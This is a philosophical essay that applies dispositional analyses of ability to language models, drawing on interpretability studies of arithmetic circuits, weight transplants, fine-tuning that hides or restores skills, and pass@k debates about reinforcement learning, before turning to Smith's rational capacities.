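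Restricting the prompts distinguishes a model that has a method for addition from one that only follows the user's method, but it leaves adding and translating with the same basis. Restricting the basis separates these two capabilities if different weights matter for each. If the same weights are essential to both, the capabilities really do share a basis.

### Calculators and notes

Lewis discusses dispositions that belong to pairs of things. A certain disc gives him a sensation of yellow when he looks at it. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together are disposed to produce the sensation when they meet. He thinks it does not matter which we say in straightforward cases. A model and a calculator can also be such a pair, if the model is disposed to send sums to the calculator and the calculator is disposed to return the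 answers. In a military example from Beverley and colleagues, one soldier can use GPS targeting equipment and another can operate surface-to-air missiles, and together they have the capability to engage enemy aircraft.

Whether we attribute the ability to the network or to the larger system matters when the network and calculator are separated, because a customer who downloads the weights does not get the calculator. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation, and they regard especially complex surrounding software as creating a new model. By this rule, a permanently connected calculator is part of the basis of the product's ability to add, but not of any ability of the network inside, since the calculator does not make the network itself better at addition. If disconnecting the calculator ends the success without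 changing the network, the ability belonged to the larger system.

External memory is harder to classify because it has most of the features that made the weights a good candidate. A file of notes persists between uses, anyone can copy it exactly, and it helps cause the outputs. Suppose a network has never learned to carry, but the product's software adds a file explaining column addition to every prompt. The product can then add, because the network follows the method in its prompt. Deleting the file would remove this ability, just as damaging the weights might. If the user instead keeps the file on her own computer and pastes it in each time, she supplies the method, and the product contributes only the ability to follow it.

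## Searching for the part of a network that carries a capability

A model's weights as a whole underlie both its ability to add and its ability to translate, so citing all of them doesn't explain what is specific to either. As Millière and Buckner describe it, researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* aim to find the particular circuit that is causally responsible for a behaviour and to work out what that circuit computes.

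In a transformer, a circuit can include two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from the position of one token to that of another. *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position, and contain hundreds or thousands of *neurons*, units that each compute a single number. Researchers find out what components do in three main ways:

- They remove a component by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many prompts, and run the network again. If it now gets sums wrong, it was probably using that component.
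- They swap activity between inputs, a method they call *activation patching*. For example, they record a component's activations for 58 + 67, then run the network on 23 + 67 and insert the recorded activations. If the answer moves from 90 towards 125, the component was carrying information about the first number.
- They transplant weights by copying some of them from a network that can do a task into a similar network that can't. If the second network can then do the task, those weights were enough to make the difference.

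### Addition on five dials

The clearest success came from a network that only did addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 58 + 67 is 12 instead of 125. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got nearly all the other pairs right.

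The trained network represents each number as a turn of a dial. On a dial with frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network uses five such dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers it combines their turns, which it can do with a rule from school trigonometry and a matching rule for sines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

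Each dial then contributes cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of every possible answer c. For the right answer, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its highest value.

A single dial would be unreliable. On the dial with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but on the dial with k = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer to 58 + 67 would score 5, and 20, which is off by 8, would score about 1.4.

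Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept only those five, its *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

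The researchers isolated a pattern in the weights. This is a narrower basis than "all the weights", even though the dials depend on the embeddings, the attention heads and most of the neurons. It suits Lewis's analysis, in which the basis is a property and need not be a removable part. Having weights that carry out these five rotations is a property of the network, and it explains the addition without a list of every weight's value.

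Whether researchers find such a pattern can depend on the mathematical tools they use. In earlier studies of modular multiplication, networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they seemed to do so because researchers had analysed multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. The paper arranged the numbers by exponent and found that only a few frequencies mattered. So failing to find a compact basis is weak evidence that none exists.

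### Helices in language models

A language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and its circuits might be quite different. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models that are small by current standards, with between six and eight billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

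Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a formula with nine terms fits GPT-J's activations for a number well. One term increases linearly with the number. The other eight are a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like a dial that returns to 0 after one period, so the number 58 is at 0 on the first dial, 3 on the second, 8 on the third and 58 on the fourth. Combining a dial with a straight line makes a helix, and they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

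They used activation patching to test whether the model relies on this structure. Across 100 pairs of prompts, inserting the real activations for the right first number raised the right answer's score by an average of 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting the nine-term formula's predictions instead raised it by 7.21, while a formula built from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

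According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads were enough to produce 83.9% of the heads' total effect. With 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts.

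Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that combines the helices, which is the most important step in their account. They suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric rules as Nanda's network, but they accept that it may use other methods at the same time. Their evidence that a helix represents the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### A bag of heuristics

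Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They used patching to find the components important for each of the four arithmetic operations, then looked at individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, one neuron is highly active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it therefore raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but raises the scores of 157 and 159 by similar amounts. Other neurons respond to other features, such as whether the first number is even. No neuron picks out the answer alone, but many small contributions together give the right number the highest score.

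In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of 16 MLP layers were enough for the model to compute the answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule, or heuristic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table of answers.

They tested this by removing neurons in two ways. Removing every neuron that followed one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Removing neurons chosen to suit the problem had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

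The problems the model got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This suggests that the typical error comes from rules that are too weak, not from a missing rule.

The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the dial of two, and one that responds to a range of answers could be using the straight-line part of the helix. The heuristics might then be how the model's later layers turn a helix into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an organized procedure, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Both accounts imply that removing the important neurons will damage addition, so removing them can't distinguish between the accounts.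 Finding the computation that combines the two numbers would help more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step.

### Transplanting 8,500 weights

Removal and patching identify components that a network uses. In an early transplant study, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few weights are enough to transfer a skill. They fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then built a new network in which each weight was

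m × (fine-tuned weight) + (1 − m) × (original weight)

with m equal to 1 for the weights they transplanted and 0 for the rest. A search procedure chose which weights to transplant, up to a limit of 0.01% of the total, or fewer than 8,500.

On a sentiment test, the network with the transplant got 92.4% right, and the fully fine-tuned network got 92.3%. On the harder task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the figures were 84.7% and 88.0%.

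In Lewis's terms, the 8,500 transplanted weights are only part of the basis for judging sentiment. They account for the difference between two networks that have almost everything else in common, including whatever RoBERTa had already learned about English. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of to their original values, they could not preserve the skill without retraining, even if they kept 90% of the weights.

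Whether a small transplant works also depends on the training method. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a common training procedure, the researchers found no small set of weights that transferred the skill well. They could find one when they penalized changes to the weights during fine-tuning. Two networks might therefore be equally good at a task even though only one has a small part that engineers can transplant.

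Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on several tasks together. The weights they found for different tasks hardly overlapped, and transplanting the weights for some tasks improved performance on those and related tasks but not on the others. This separation would be impossible if the basis of every capability were all the weights. But the result applies only to what a model gains from fine-tuning, and the ability to do addition usually comes from a model's main training.

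### When removing a part changes little

If a model can still add after researchers have removed a component, it is tempting to infer that the component is no part of the basis. The 29-point drop in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment shows why this is unsafe. They explain that each problem depends on several types of rule, so the others can still favour the right answer when one is missing. (Some neurons also fail to respond to problems that their rule should cover.)

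This explanation requires only overlap, in which the remaining neurons keep working as before. A network might also compensate, with some components contributing more after another is removed. The drop in accuracy does not distinguish overlap from compensation. Detecting compensation would require comparing what the remaining components contribute before and after the removal.

On Lewis's analysis, a component can belong to the basis of a capability whether or not the capability survives its removal. The analysis concerns what would happen if the thing kept its basis, whereas a removal experiment shows what happens without part of it. If a bridge has more cables than it needs, it will stand after someone cuts one, but that cable was carrying some of the load before it was cut.

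A component that would contribute only after another failed is more like a standby generator, which does not help power the light while the mains supply is working. It is not yet part of the ability's basis, although it would let the network keep the ability on a new basis. An engineer trying to remove a dangerous capability would need to find both the current basis and the backup component.

### More than one circuit

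Networks that do the same task can have different circuits. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival method for modular addition called Pizza, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change which circuit a network learns. The paper nevertheless claims that these circuits share a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports trigonometric addition even in a network that generates pictures. A dispositional account can accommodate this variation because it already allows different things to have different bases for the same disposition.

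It is more awkward if several circuits seem to explain the same behaviour in one network. The boundary of a circuit depends partly on the researchers' standards. Kantamneni and Tegmark included enough MLP layers to account for 95% of the layers' total effect, but accepted a lower proportion for attention heads. Stricter standards would have given them a larger circuit. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covered, and a different threshold would have changed how many neurons qualified. Anyone who claims that some circuit *is* the basis of addition therefore needs to say how much of the behaviour it reproduces, and on which problems.

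### One basis, several or none?

Suppose Nikankin and colleagues are right that a model adds using many small rules. Someone who thinks that being able to add means having a general procedure, such as column addition, may say that the model only appears to add and that its ability has no basis.

Lewis's analysis does not require a basis to be so tidy. Having all the relevant neurons, and the components that supply their inputs, is an intrinsic property of the model, and together with the prompt it causes the right answer. The rules are also relevant to addition. The sum of two even numbers must be even, whereas the link between damage and forgery in Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin is a coincidence. A model that combines enough such rules is doing something closer to working out the answer than Kevin is.

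Whether there is one basis or several depends on how we describe the ability. The global ability to add, in Whittle's terms, has one large and disorderly basis, the whole collection of rules. Local abilities to answer particular sums have smaller bases within it. Different sums involve different, overlapping sets of rules, so the model's disposition to answer 226 + 68 with 294 has a different basis from its disposition to answer 31 + 14 with 45. No single rule is the basis of even one local ability, because one rule alone would leave too many possible answers.

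A single ability can also have two bases in a stronger sense. Midway through training, Nanda's network had developed much of its trigonometric circuit but still had its memorized answers, so it had two ways to reach the same answer for pairs in the training set. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly hypothesizes that two families of circuit matter in modular addition, one that memorizes and one that generalizes.

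If a model adds by a general procedure, its success on some sums is good evidence that it will succeed on others that the procedure covers. If it relies on a collection of rules, success in one range of sums is weaker evidence about another, because the model may use different rules there. Removing some of those rules could also leave a model that adds correctly except on one class of problem.

### What a circuit can establish

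Even a complete account of addition would not settle whether models have capabilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers Borsboom's theory of psychological testing, on which a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that this demands too much of the present evidence. Interpretability research has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, among which he includes addition, and has not shown robust links between a model's internal structure and its reasoning. He doesn't think people should therefore stop ascribing capabilities to models, since doing so helps them describe and predict what models do. (His own proposal is to define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to tasks.)

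A dispositional account requires less than Borsboom's. A capability must have some basis in the model, but it doesn't need a separate structure of its own, and the weights can be that basis before anyone has found a circuit. Freiesleben's objection is stronger when we compare models. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B divides numbers into single digits, so it must need an additional method for combining them. If GPT-J and Gemma add in different ways, there may be no single internal quantity that the better adder has more of and that explains its higher score.

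In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers cannot interpret internal mechanisms properly without studying behaviour in varied situations. They focus on claims that models have beliefs, desires or intentions. One of their examples draws on research including Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which used circuit tracing. In this method, researchers replace parts of a model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs, then follow how activity in one component affects another.

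A trace of Anthropic's model Claude writing a rhyming couplet suggested that the model had selected "hat" as the last word, but that "cat" was still influencing the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model had not committed to "hat" in the way a person with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan available while carrying out the first. The internal evidence fits both interpretations, and they think only behaviour across different situations could show which is right.

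Addition is an easier case, because people agree on what counts as a right answer. In both studies of arithmetic in language models, interpretability researchers started from behaviour. They ran their patching experiments on problems that the models got right, then looked for the causes of that success. Without the models' answers to sums, nobody would have reason to describe a set of rotations as addition. Friedman and Duede borrow a similar point from neuroscience, that studying an ostrich feather by itself would not lead anyone to discover flight.

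But their argument does limit what the addition circuits show. Nikankin and colleagues used prompts of four tokens, such as "226 – 68 =", and a model might use other components to add up a restaurant bill described in a paragraph. Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capability. They also warn that results in one context may not hold in another.

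Knowing the mechanism can help a tester choose those contexts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. A tester could not learn this from GPT-J's success on thousands of two-digit sums. If she knew it, she would test sums with three-digit numbers separately before claiming that GPT-J can add them.

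## Whether training adds, hides or removes a capability

A network can contain a working circuit for addition even if its users never see a sum. Suppose a school uses a language model as an arithmetic tutor and wants pupils to get hints instead of answers. In one version of the product, the network answers 58 + 67 with "125" and a separate program deletes the number before the pupil sees it. Harding and Sharadin hold that a network and a perfect filter of this kind together lack the ability, but that the network itself keeps its general ability, which the filter masks. This seems right, because the filter is outside the network, as packing is outside the glass it protects, and removing it doesn't change the weights.

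In another version, the developer has fine-tuned the network itself, with no filter, until it replies to every sum with a hint, such as "Start with the units." The weights now contain both whatever stops the network from giving the answer and whatever remains of its method for adding. The fine-tuning may have left the addition circuit intact and diverted its result, or it may have destroyed the circuit. A pupil can't tell which, because the hints are the same in both cases.

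*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ideas of capability that lead to different conclusions about this tutor. On the first, a capability is a match between the model's outputs and some function over a stated set of inputs, so a tutor that gives a hint for every sum in the set can't add over that set. On the second, a model can add if it contains any circuit that can perform addition, even one that is never active, so a tutor with an intact circuit can add. Someone who prefers the second idea will want to call the hinting a mask, but this mask would be inside the thing whose disposition it blocks, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

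### The strong man and the aluminium

Clarke argued in *Intrinsic finks* (2008) that a thing's own properties can be finks. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, reports Clarke's example of a strong man who has acquired a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. The man would never lift anything heavy, but Clarke thinks he is strong until he touches such an object. Clarke's example of an internal mask is a childhood game of American football in which he broke clear of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he had the power to score, but his tendency to drop the ball masked it.

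Choi replies that this reasoning has absurd consequences. Aluminium has the sort of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on its surface and protects it. If the strong man is still strong, then aluminium should be disposed to rust, and its oxide layer should be a mask. Likewise, a healthy bird in flight should be disposed to fall, because it is heavy enough to do so. Choi concludes that a thing is not disposed to give a response that its own make-up would prevent. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, also denies that dispositions can have intrinsic finks.

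Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, apply this view to a puzzle that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. A person has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, and the puzzle is what makes it true that she was adding rather than following another rule that has given the same answers so far. One answer is that she is disposed to give the sum of any pair, but with long enough numbers she would die before she finished. Defenders of this answer say that her mortality only interferes with the disposition. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of the interfering factors are fairly permanent and belong to the person herself, so she has no straightforward disposition for them to mask.

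Their verdict is easy to accept for simple machines. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, mention an adder circuit for eight-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. If the circuit keeps only eight bits of the result, it answers 200 + 100 with 44, because it drops the bit worth 256. The circuit adds within a certain range. It would be odd to say that it is disposed to answer 300 and that its size masks this disposition.

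Clarke's opponents ask for a principled way to separate the strong man from the aluminium. Kittle suggests comparing the circumstances in which each disposition should show itself, and how often it must do so. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would score on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it on 20%. He can have both dispositions, and the second can mask the first. A bird that flies in nearly every ordinary case can't also be disposed to fall in those cases, if being so disposed means falling in nearly all of them, but it can be disposed to fall in a vacuum.

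By this standard, a tutor that gives hints to 70% of pupils and tells the other 30% the sum might have both dispositions. A tutor that always gives pupils hints has no disposition to tell them the sum, though it may have a disposition to tell teachers. This is a sensible way to describe the tutor's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether a tutor that gives hints still has an intact circuit for computing sums.

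Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, offers a test that bears more directly on the circuit. He imagines a robot that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A device in the robot disconnects the battery at the first touch, so nobody is harmed. An engineer could detach this device without altering anything else. Someone who denies that the robot was disposed to electrocute people must say that it acquires this disposition when the device is detached. But the only change is the absence of the device, and Tugby argues that an absence can't be the basis of a disposition. It is simpler to say that the robot had the disposition all along.

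Tugby concludes that a thing has an internal fink if it has a part that we would ordinarily take to give it the disposition, and if the interfering factor can be removed without making any other positive change. Aluminium fails the second condition, because it can't be stopped from forming an oxide layer without turning it into a different material, such as an alloy. Tugby accepts that birds are disposed to fall, since they have to work so hard to stay up.

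An opponent could still answer that the battery and wiring have the disposition but the robot as a whole does not. This distinction would matter little to an engineer, because either way the robot is lethal once the device comes off. The useful part of Tugby's test is removing something without adding anything, which researchers can try on a network.

### Weights that stay put

Lewis's repaired analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* implies that the strong man is strong, since he would lift a heavy object if he touched it and kept the properties that make him strong. The tutor's case is different. Its weights don't change when a pupil asks a question, so it keeps its addition circuit anyway. Supposing that it keeps the circuit therefore changes nothing, and the pupil still gets a hint. Fine-tuning has thus added at most a mask, and Lewis's clause about keeping the basis deals only with finks.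 Read literally, his analysis implies that the tutor is not disposed to answer "125" when a pupil asks for 58 + 67.

The result is different if the response we choose is computing 125 in the middle layers, which the tutor may be disposed to do whenever it reads the question. Jain and colleagues allow for this in their definition, by which a model has a capability over a range of inputs if, for each input, a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right result, even if the model never outputs it.

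We could also change the stimulus to include further training. The tutor might be disposed to answer sums after another hundred steps of fine-tuning. But a network with random weights may also be disposed to answer sums after enough steps, and it can't add yet, just as Vetter's non-swimmer can't swim yet even though she could take lessons.

### Reviving an ability or teaching it

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the tutor on solved sums, and it starts to give correct answers. The new training may have removed a mask, or it may have taught the network to add. Harding and Sharadin treat the network before and after fine-tuning as two models, so they attribute the correct answers to the later one. They accept these answers as indirect evidence about the earlier model if the fine-tuning needed very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computation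 might measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

The strength of this evidence depends on how fast a network without the ability would learn it. If a similar network that has never seen arithmetic also learns to add in a hundred steps, the tutor's quick recovery is no evidence that it already had the ability. Worked solutions in the examples can also weaken the evidence, because they can supply a method, just as a long prompt can. The developer could guard against this by fine-tuning only on sums that involve no carrying and then testing sums that do. If the tutor carried correctly straight away, it could hardly have learned to carry from those examples.

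### Counting letters

Jain and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using small transformers. They trained the networks on strings of letters, with tasks that included counting how often the letter *a* occurs, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. They call a small change on top of an old capability a *wrapper*.

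After this fine-tuning, some networks seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. The researchers then deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of *a*. In networks whose original training had rarely included counting *b* and whose fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old performance, while performance on the new task fell.

This comes close to satisfying Tugby's second condition, since deletion only takes something away. Removal can still create something new, as when a sculptor carves a statue from marble, but the small number of deletions counts against the researchers having created a new ability this way. Choosing 10 neurons out of 1,000, for example, conveys fewer than 80 bits of information, about as much as ten letters of text. That may be enough to select a method the network already has, but it is very little for specifying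 a new one.

The researchers also trained the fine-tuned networks to count *a* again. Networks whose original training had included counting *b* fairly often recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those whose original training had rarely included it needed about 3,000. Networks that had originally learned to count *b* but not *a* reached perfect accuracy on counting *a* only after about 4,500 steps, and only with the larger of two step sizes. The fast recoveries are good evidence that the ability had survived fine-tuning. Recovery in 3,000 steps is much weaker evidence, because related skills could explain some of the difference between 3,000 and 4,500.

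Fine-tuning can hide an old ability, but it can also damage it. When the researchers used larger steps to fine-tune networks that had little training in counting *b*, a probe was less successful at reading the number of *a*'s from the activations.

### Stories with a twist

In the same paper, a more realistic experiment used models that write short English stories to order. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. Another model, whose original training had contained no twists, received the same final training. The figures below are the percentages of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, for this comparison model and for one of the fine-tuned models that began at the same level:

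| Steps of final training | Model that had learned twists and then stopped | Model that had never learned twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

By 3,000 steps, the model that had never learned twists was writing them at least as often as the model that had. All the evidence that an ability survived comes from the first few hundred steps, so a tester who looked only at the end of training would see no sign that the models' histories differed.

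These percentages are probably rough. Nearly all the figures that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about sixteen stories. If so, 56% and 31% are nine stories and five. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the comparison model after 30 steps and again after 300. But some of the six had never fully stopped writing twists. One still wrote them in 69% of its stories before the final training began, so its lead isn't evidence of a hidden ability.

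Fine-tuning on twists may also require less new learning than fine-tuning on sums, since a model that can already write a coherent story needs only one more device to include a twist. Testing whether a tutor had lost the ability to add would require repeating the comparison with addition.

### What a model leaves out

Models often omit content when nothing suggests that training prevents them from producing it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three commercial models for short stories and practical advice about ten situations, such as a conflict between two people or a shortage of time. None of the 300 answers resolved the problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without an intelligible cause. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials.

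This shows that what a model ordinarily writes is a poor guide to what it can write, but it is weak evidence for Shigemura's further claim that the models *suppress* such endings. A novelist who never ends a book with a miracle may simply prefer other endings. To show that training suppressed these endings, Shigemura would have had to find that the same models produced them more often before that training, and he made no such comparison. He also judged all 300 answers himself and didn't count doubtful cases. Finally, listing miraculous solutions is a different task from writing a story, so a high score on the list doesn't establish that the models could build a good story around one.

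### Two hundred and fifty-six attempts

The most practically important dispute concerns reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This training greatly improves models' performance on such problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether models gain new abilities or only make better use of those they had as *base models*, before the reinforcement learning.

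They used a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Whether a trained model scores higher than its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 50% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 1% and the trained model 25%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 92% chance of solving either problem at least once, so it averages 92%, while the trained model averages 50%.

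Yue and colleagues found this reversal in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and image problems. Trained models solved more problems than base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved, within 128 attempts, about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the proportion of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

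With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The researchers also found, in a check of only two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to solutions the trained model had written.

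Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. The first claim is well supported. It is less clear why the trained model failed on problems that the base model solved. Making the trained model's sampling more random helped a little but didn't close the gap, so the way tokens were sampled doesn't fully explain the loss. The training may have destroyed the ability to solve those problems, or it may have hidden it, as the fine-tuning in Jain and colleagues' experiments did. Yue and colleagues didn't retrain the models to find out which.

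The paper contrasts reinforcement learning with *distillation*, in which a model learns from long solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model with seven billion weights did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This would be expected if the stronger model's solutions supplied new methods. In reinforcement learning, a program that only marks answers right or wrong supplies far less information per attempt.

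### Learning to add twenty digits

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of solving each problem. If the probability is below a tiny threshold ε, the model effectively can't solve the problem. If it is above a higher threshold δ, the model can solve the problem reliably rather than by a lucky guess. The model's results vary a great deal on problems between the two thresholds, which the paper describes as the frontier of its learning.

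If δ is 40%, for example, a model whose success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 50% has acquired a capability, whereas on Yue and colleagues' measure it already had that capability. Both descriptions fit the same results. As with other rare successes, the choice between them should depend on whether the user can check many answers or has to act on the first.

The paper's title also suggests how improving old skills could produce what looks like a new one. Suppose a pupil adding two twenty-digit numbers has a 70% chance of getting each column right, independently of the others. She will get the whole sum right about 0.08% of the time. If practice raises her chance on each column to 95%, she will get the whole sum right about 36% of the time. She has learned no new rule, and her teacher could fairly say either that she has learned to add long numbers or that she has become more careful at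 something she already knew how to do.

Reinforcement learning would have trouble getting her there if she practised only on twenty-digit sums. With eight attempts at each sum, the number Yue and colleagues used in their own training runs, she would solve only about 0.6% of the sums at least once, so there would hardly ever be a success to reinforce. With five-digit sums, she would solve about 77% at least once, and she could improve on those before moving on to longer ones. Training ordered this way follows a *curriculum*, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

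The pupil's case suggests how such a claim could be true even if Yue and colleagues were right about the training they tested. They left open whether more extensive training would surpass the base model. The case also shows how hard the claim is to prove with pass@k, since low success rates are easy to miss. Before she practised, the pupil had about a 44% chance of getting a twenty-digit sum wrong 1,024 times in a row. When a base model fails a problem that often, a critic can still say that more attempts would have revealed the ability. But with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picked tokens at random would produce the solution, and nobody would credit it with the ability.

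## Smith's rational capacities and instruction following

People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. Smith (2003), in *Rational Capacities*, asks how such a failure differs from that of someone who lacks the ability. Vihvelin and Fara define an ability by what happens when the agent tries. Smith looks instead at how the agent would think, or what she would want, in a range of situations similar to the one in which she failed.

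### One drinker, three descriptions

Smith takes his example from Gary Watson. A woman has another drink, although it will leave her unfit to do something she is obliged to do. If she is *reckless*, she knows the risk and thinks the drink is worth it. If she is *weak-willed*, she thinks she ought not to have the drink but has it anyway. If she is *compulsive*, she also thinks she ought not to have it, but her desire for it is irresistible. Most people would blame the reckless and weak-willed drinkers and excuse the compulsive one.

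It is hard to say how weakness differs from compulsion, since the weak-willed drinker and the compulsive drinker both act against their better judgment. The weak-willed drinker may also have been unable to resist, given how weak her will was that evening. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, explains that Watson therefore stopped looking for the difference in what each drinker could have done at the time. On his view, the weak-willed drinker gives in to a desire that someone with normal self-control would resist, while the compulsive drinker's desire would defeat normal self-control too.

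Smith thinks that the difference does lie in what this particular woman could have done. Cohen and Handfield write in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* that he explains the difference with two capacities, one for forming the belief that the evidence supports and one for desiring to act on that belief. The reckless drinker has the capacity to judge correctly but doesn't exercise it. The weak-willed drinker judges correctly but doesn't exercise her capacity to desire accordingly, and the compulsive drinker lacks that capacity. This explanation depends on what it means to have a capacity without exercising it.

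### The answer John could have given

To explain this, Smith uses another example, which Hieronymi quotes at length. John is in the middle of a complicated philosophical argument when someone asks him a crucial question. There is a good answer, but he can't think of it. Later he does, in one of three ways:

- *Ignorant John* goes home, reads some papers on the topic and learns the answer from them.
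- *Blanking John* thinks of the answer while driving home, without having learned anything new, and feels that it was obvious all along.
- *Fluky John* also thinks of the answer without reading anything, but has no idea why it occurred to him.

Smith holds that Blanking John could have answered when asked, but Ignorant John and Fluky John could not. He considers several explanations of this difference before settling on one.

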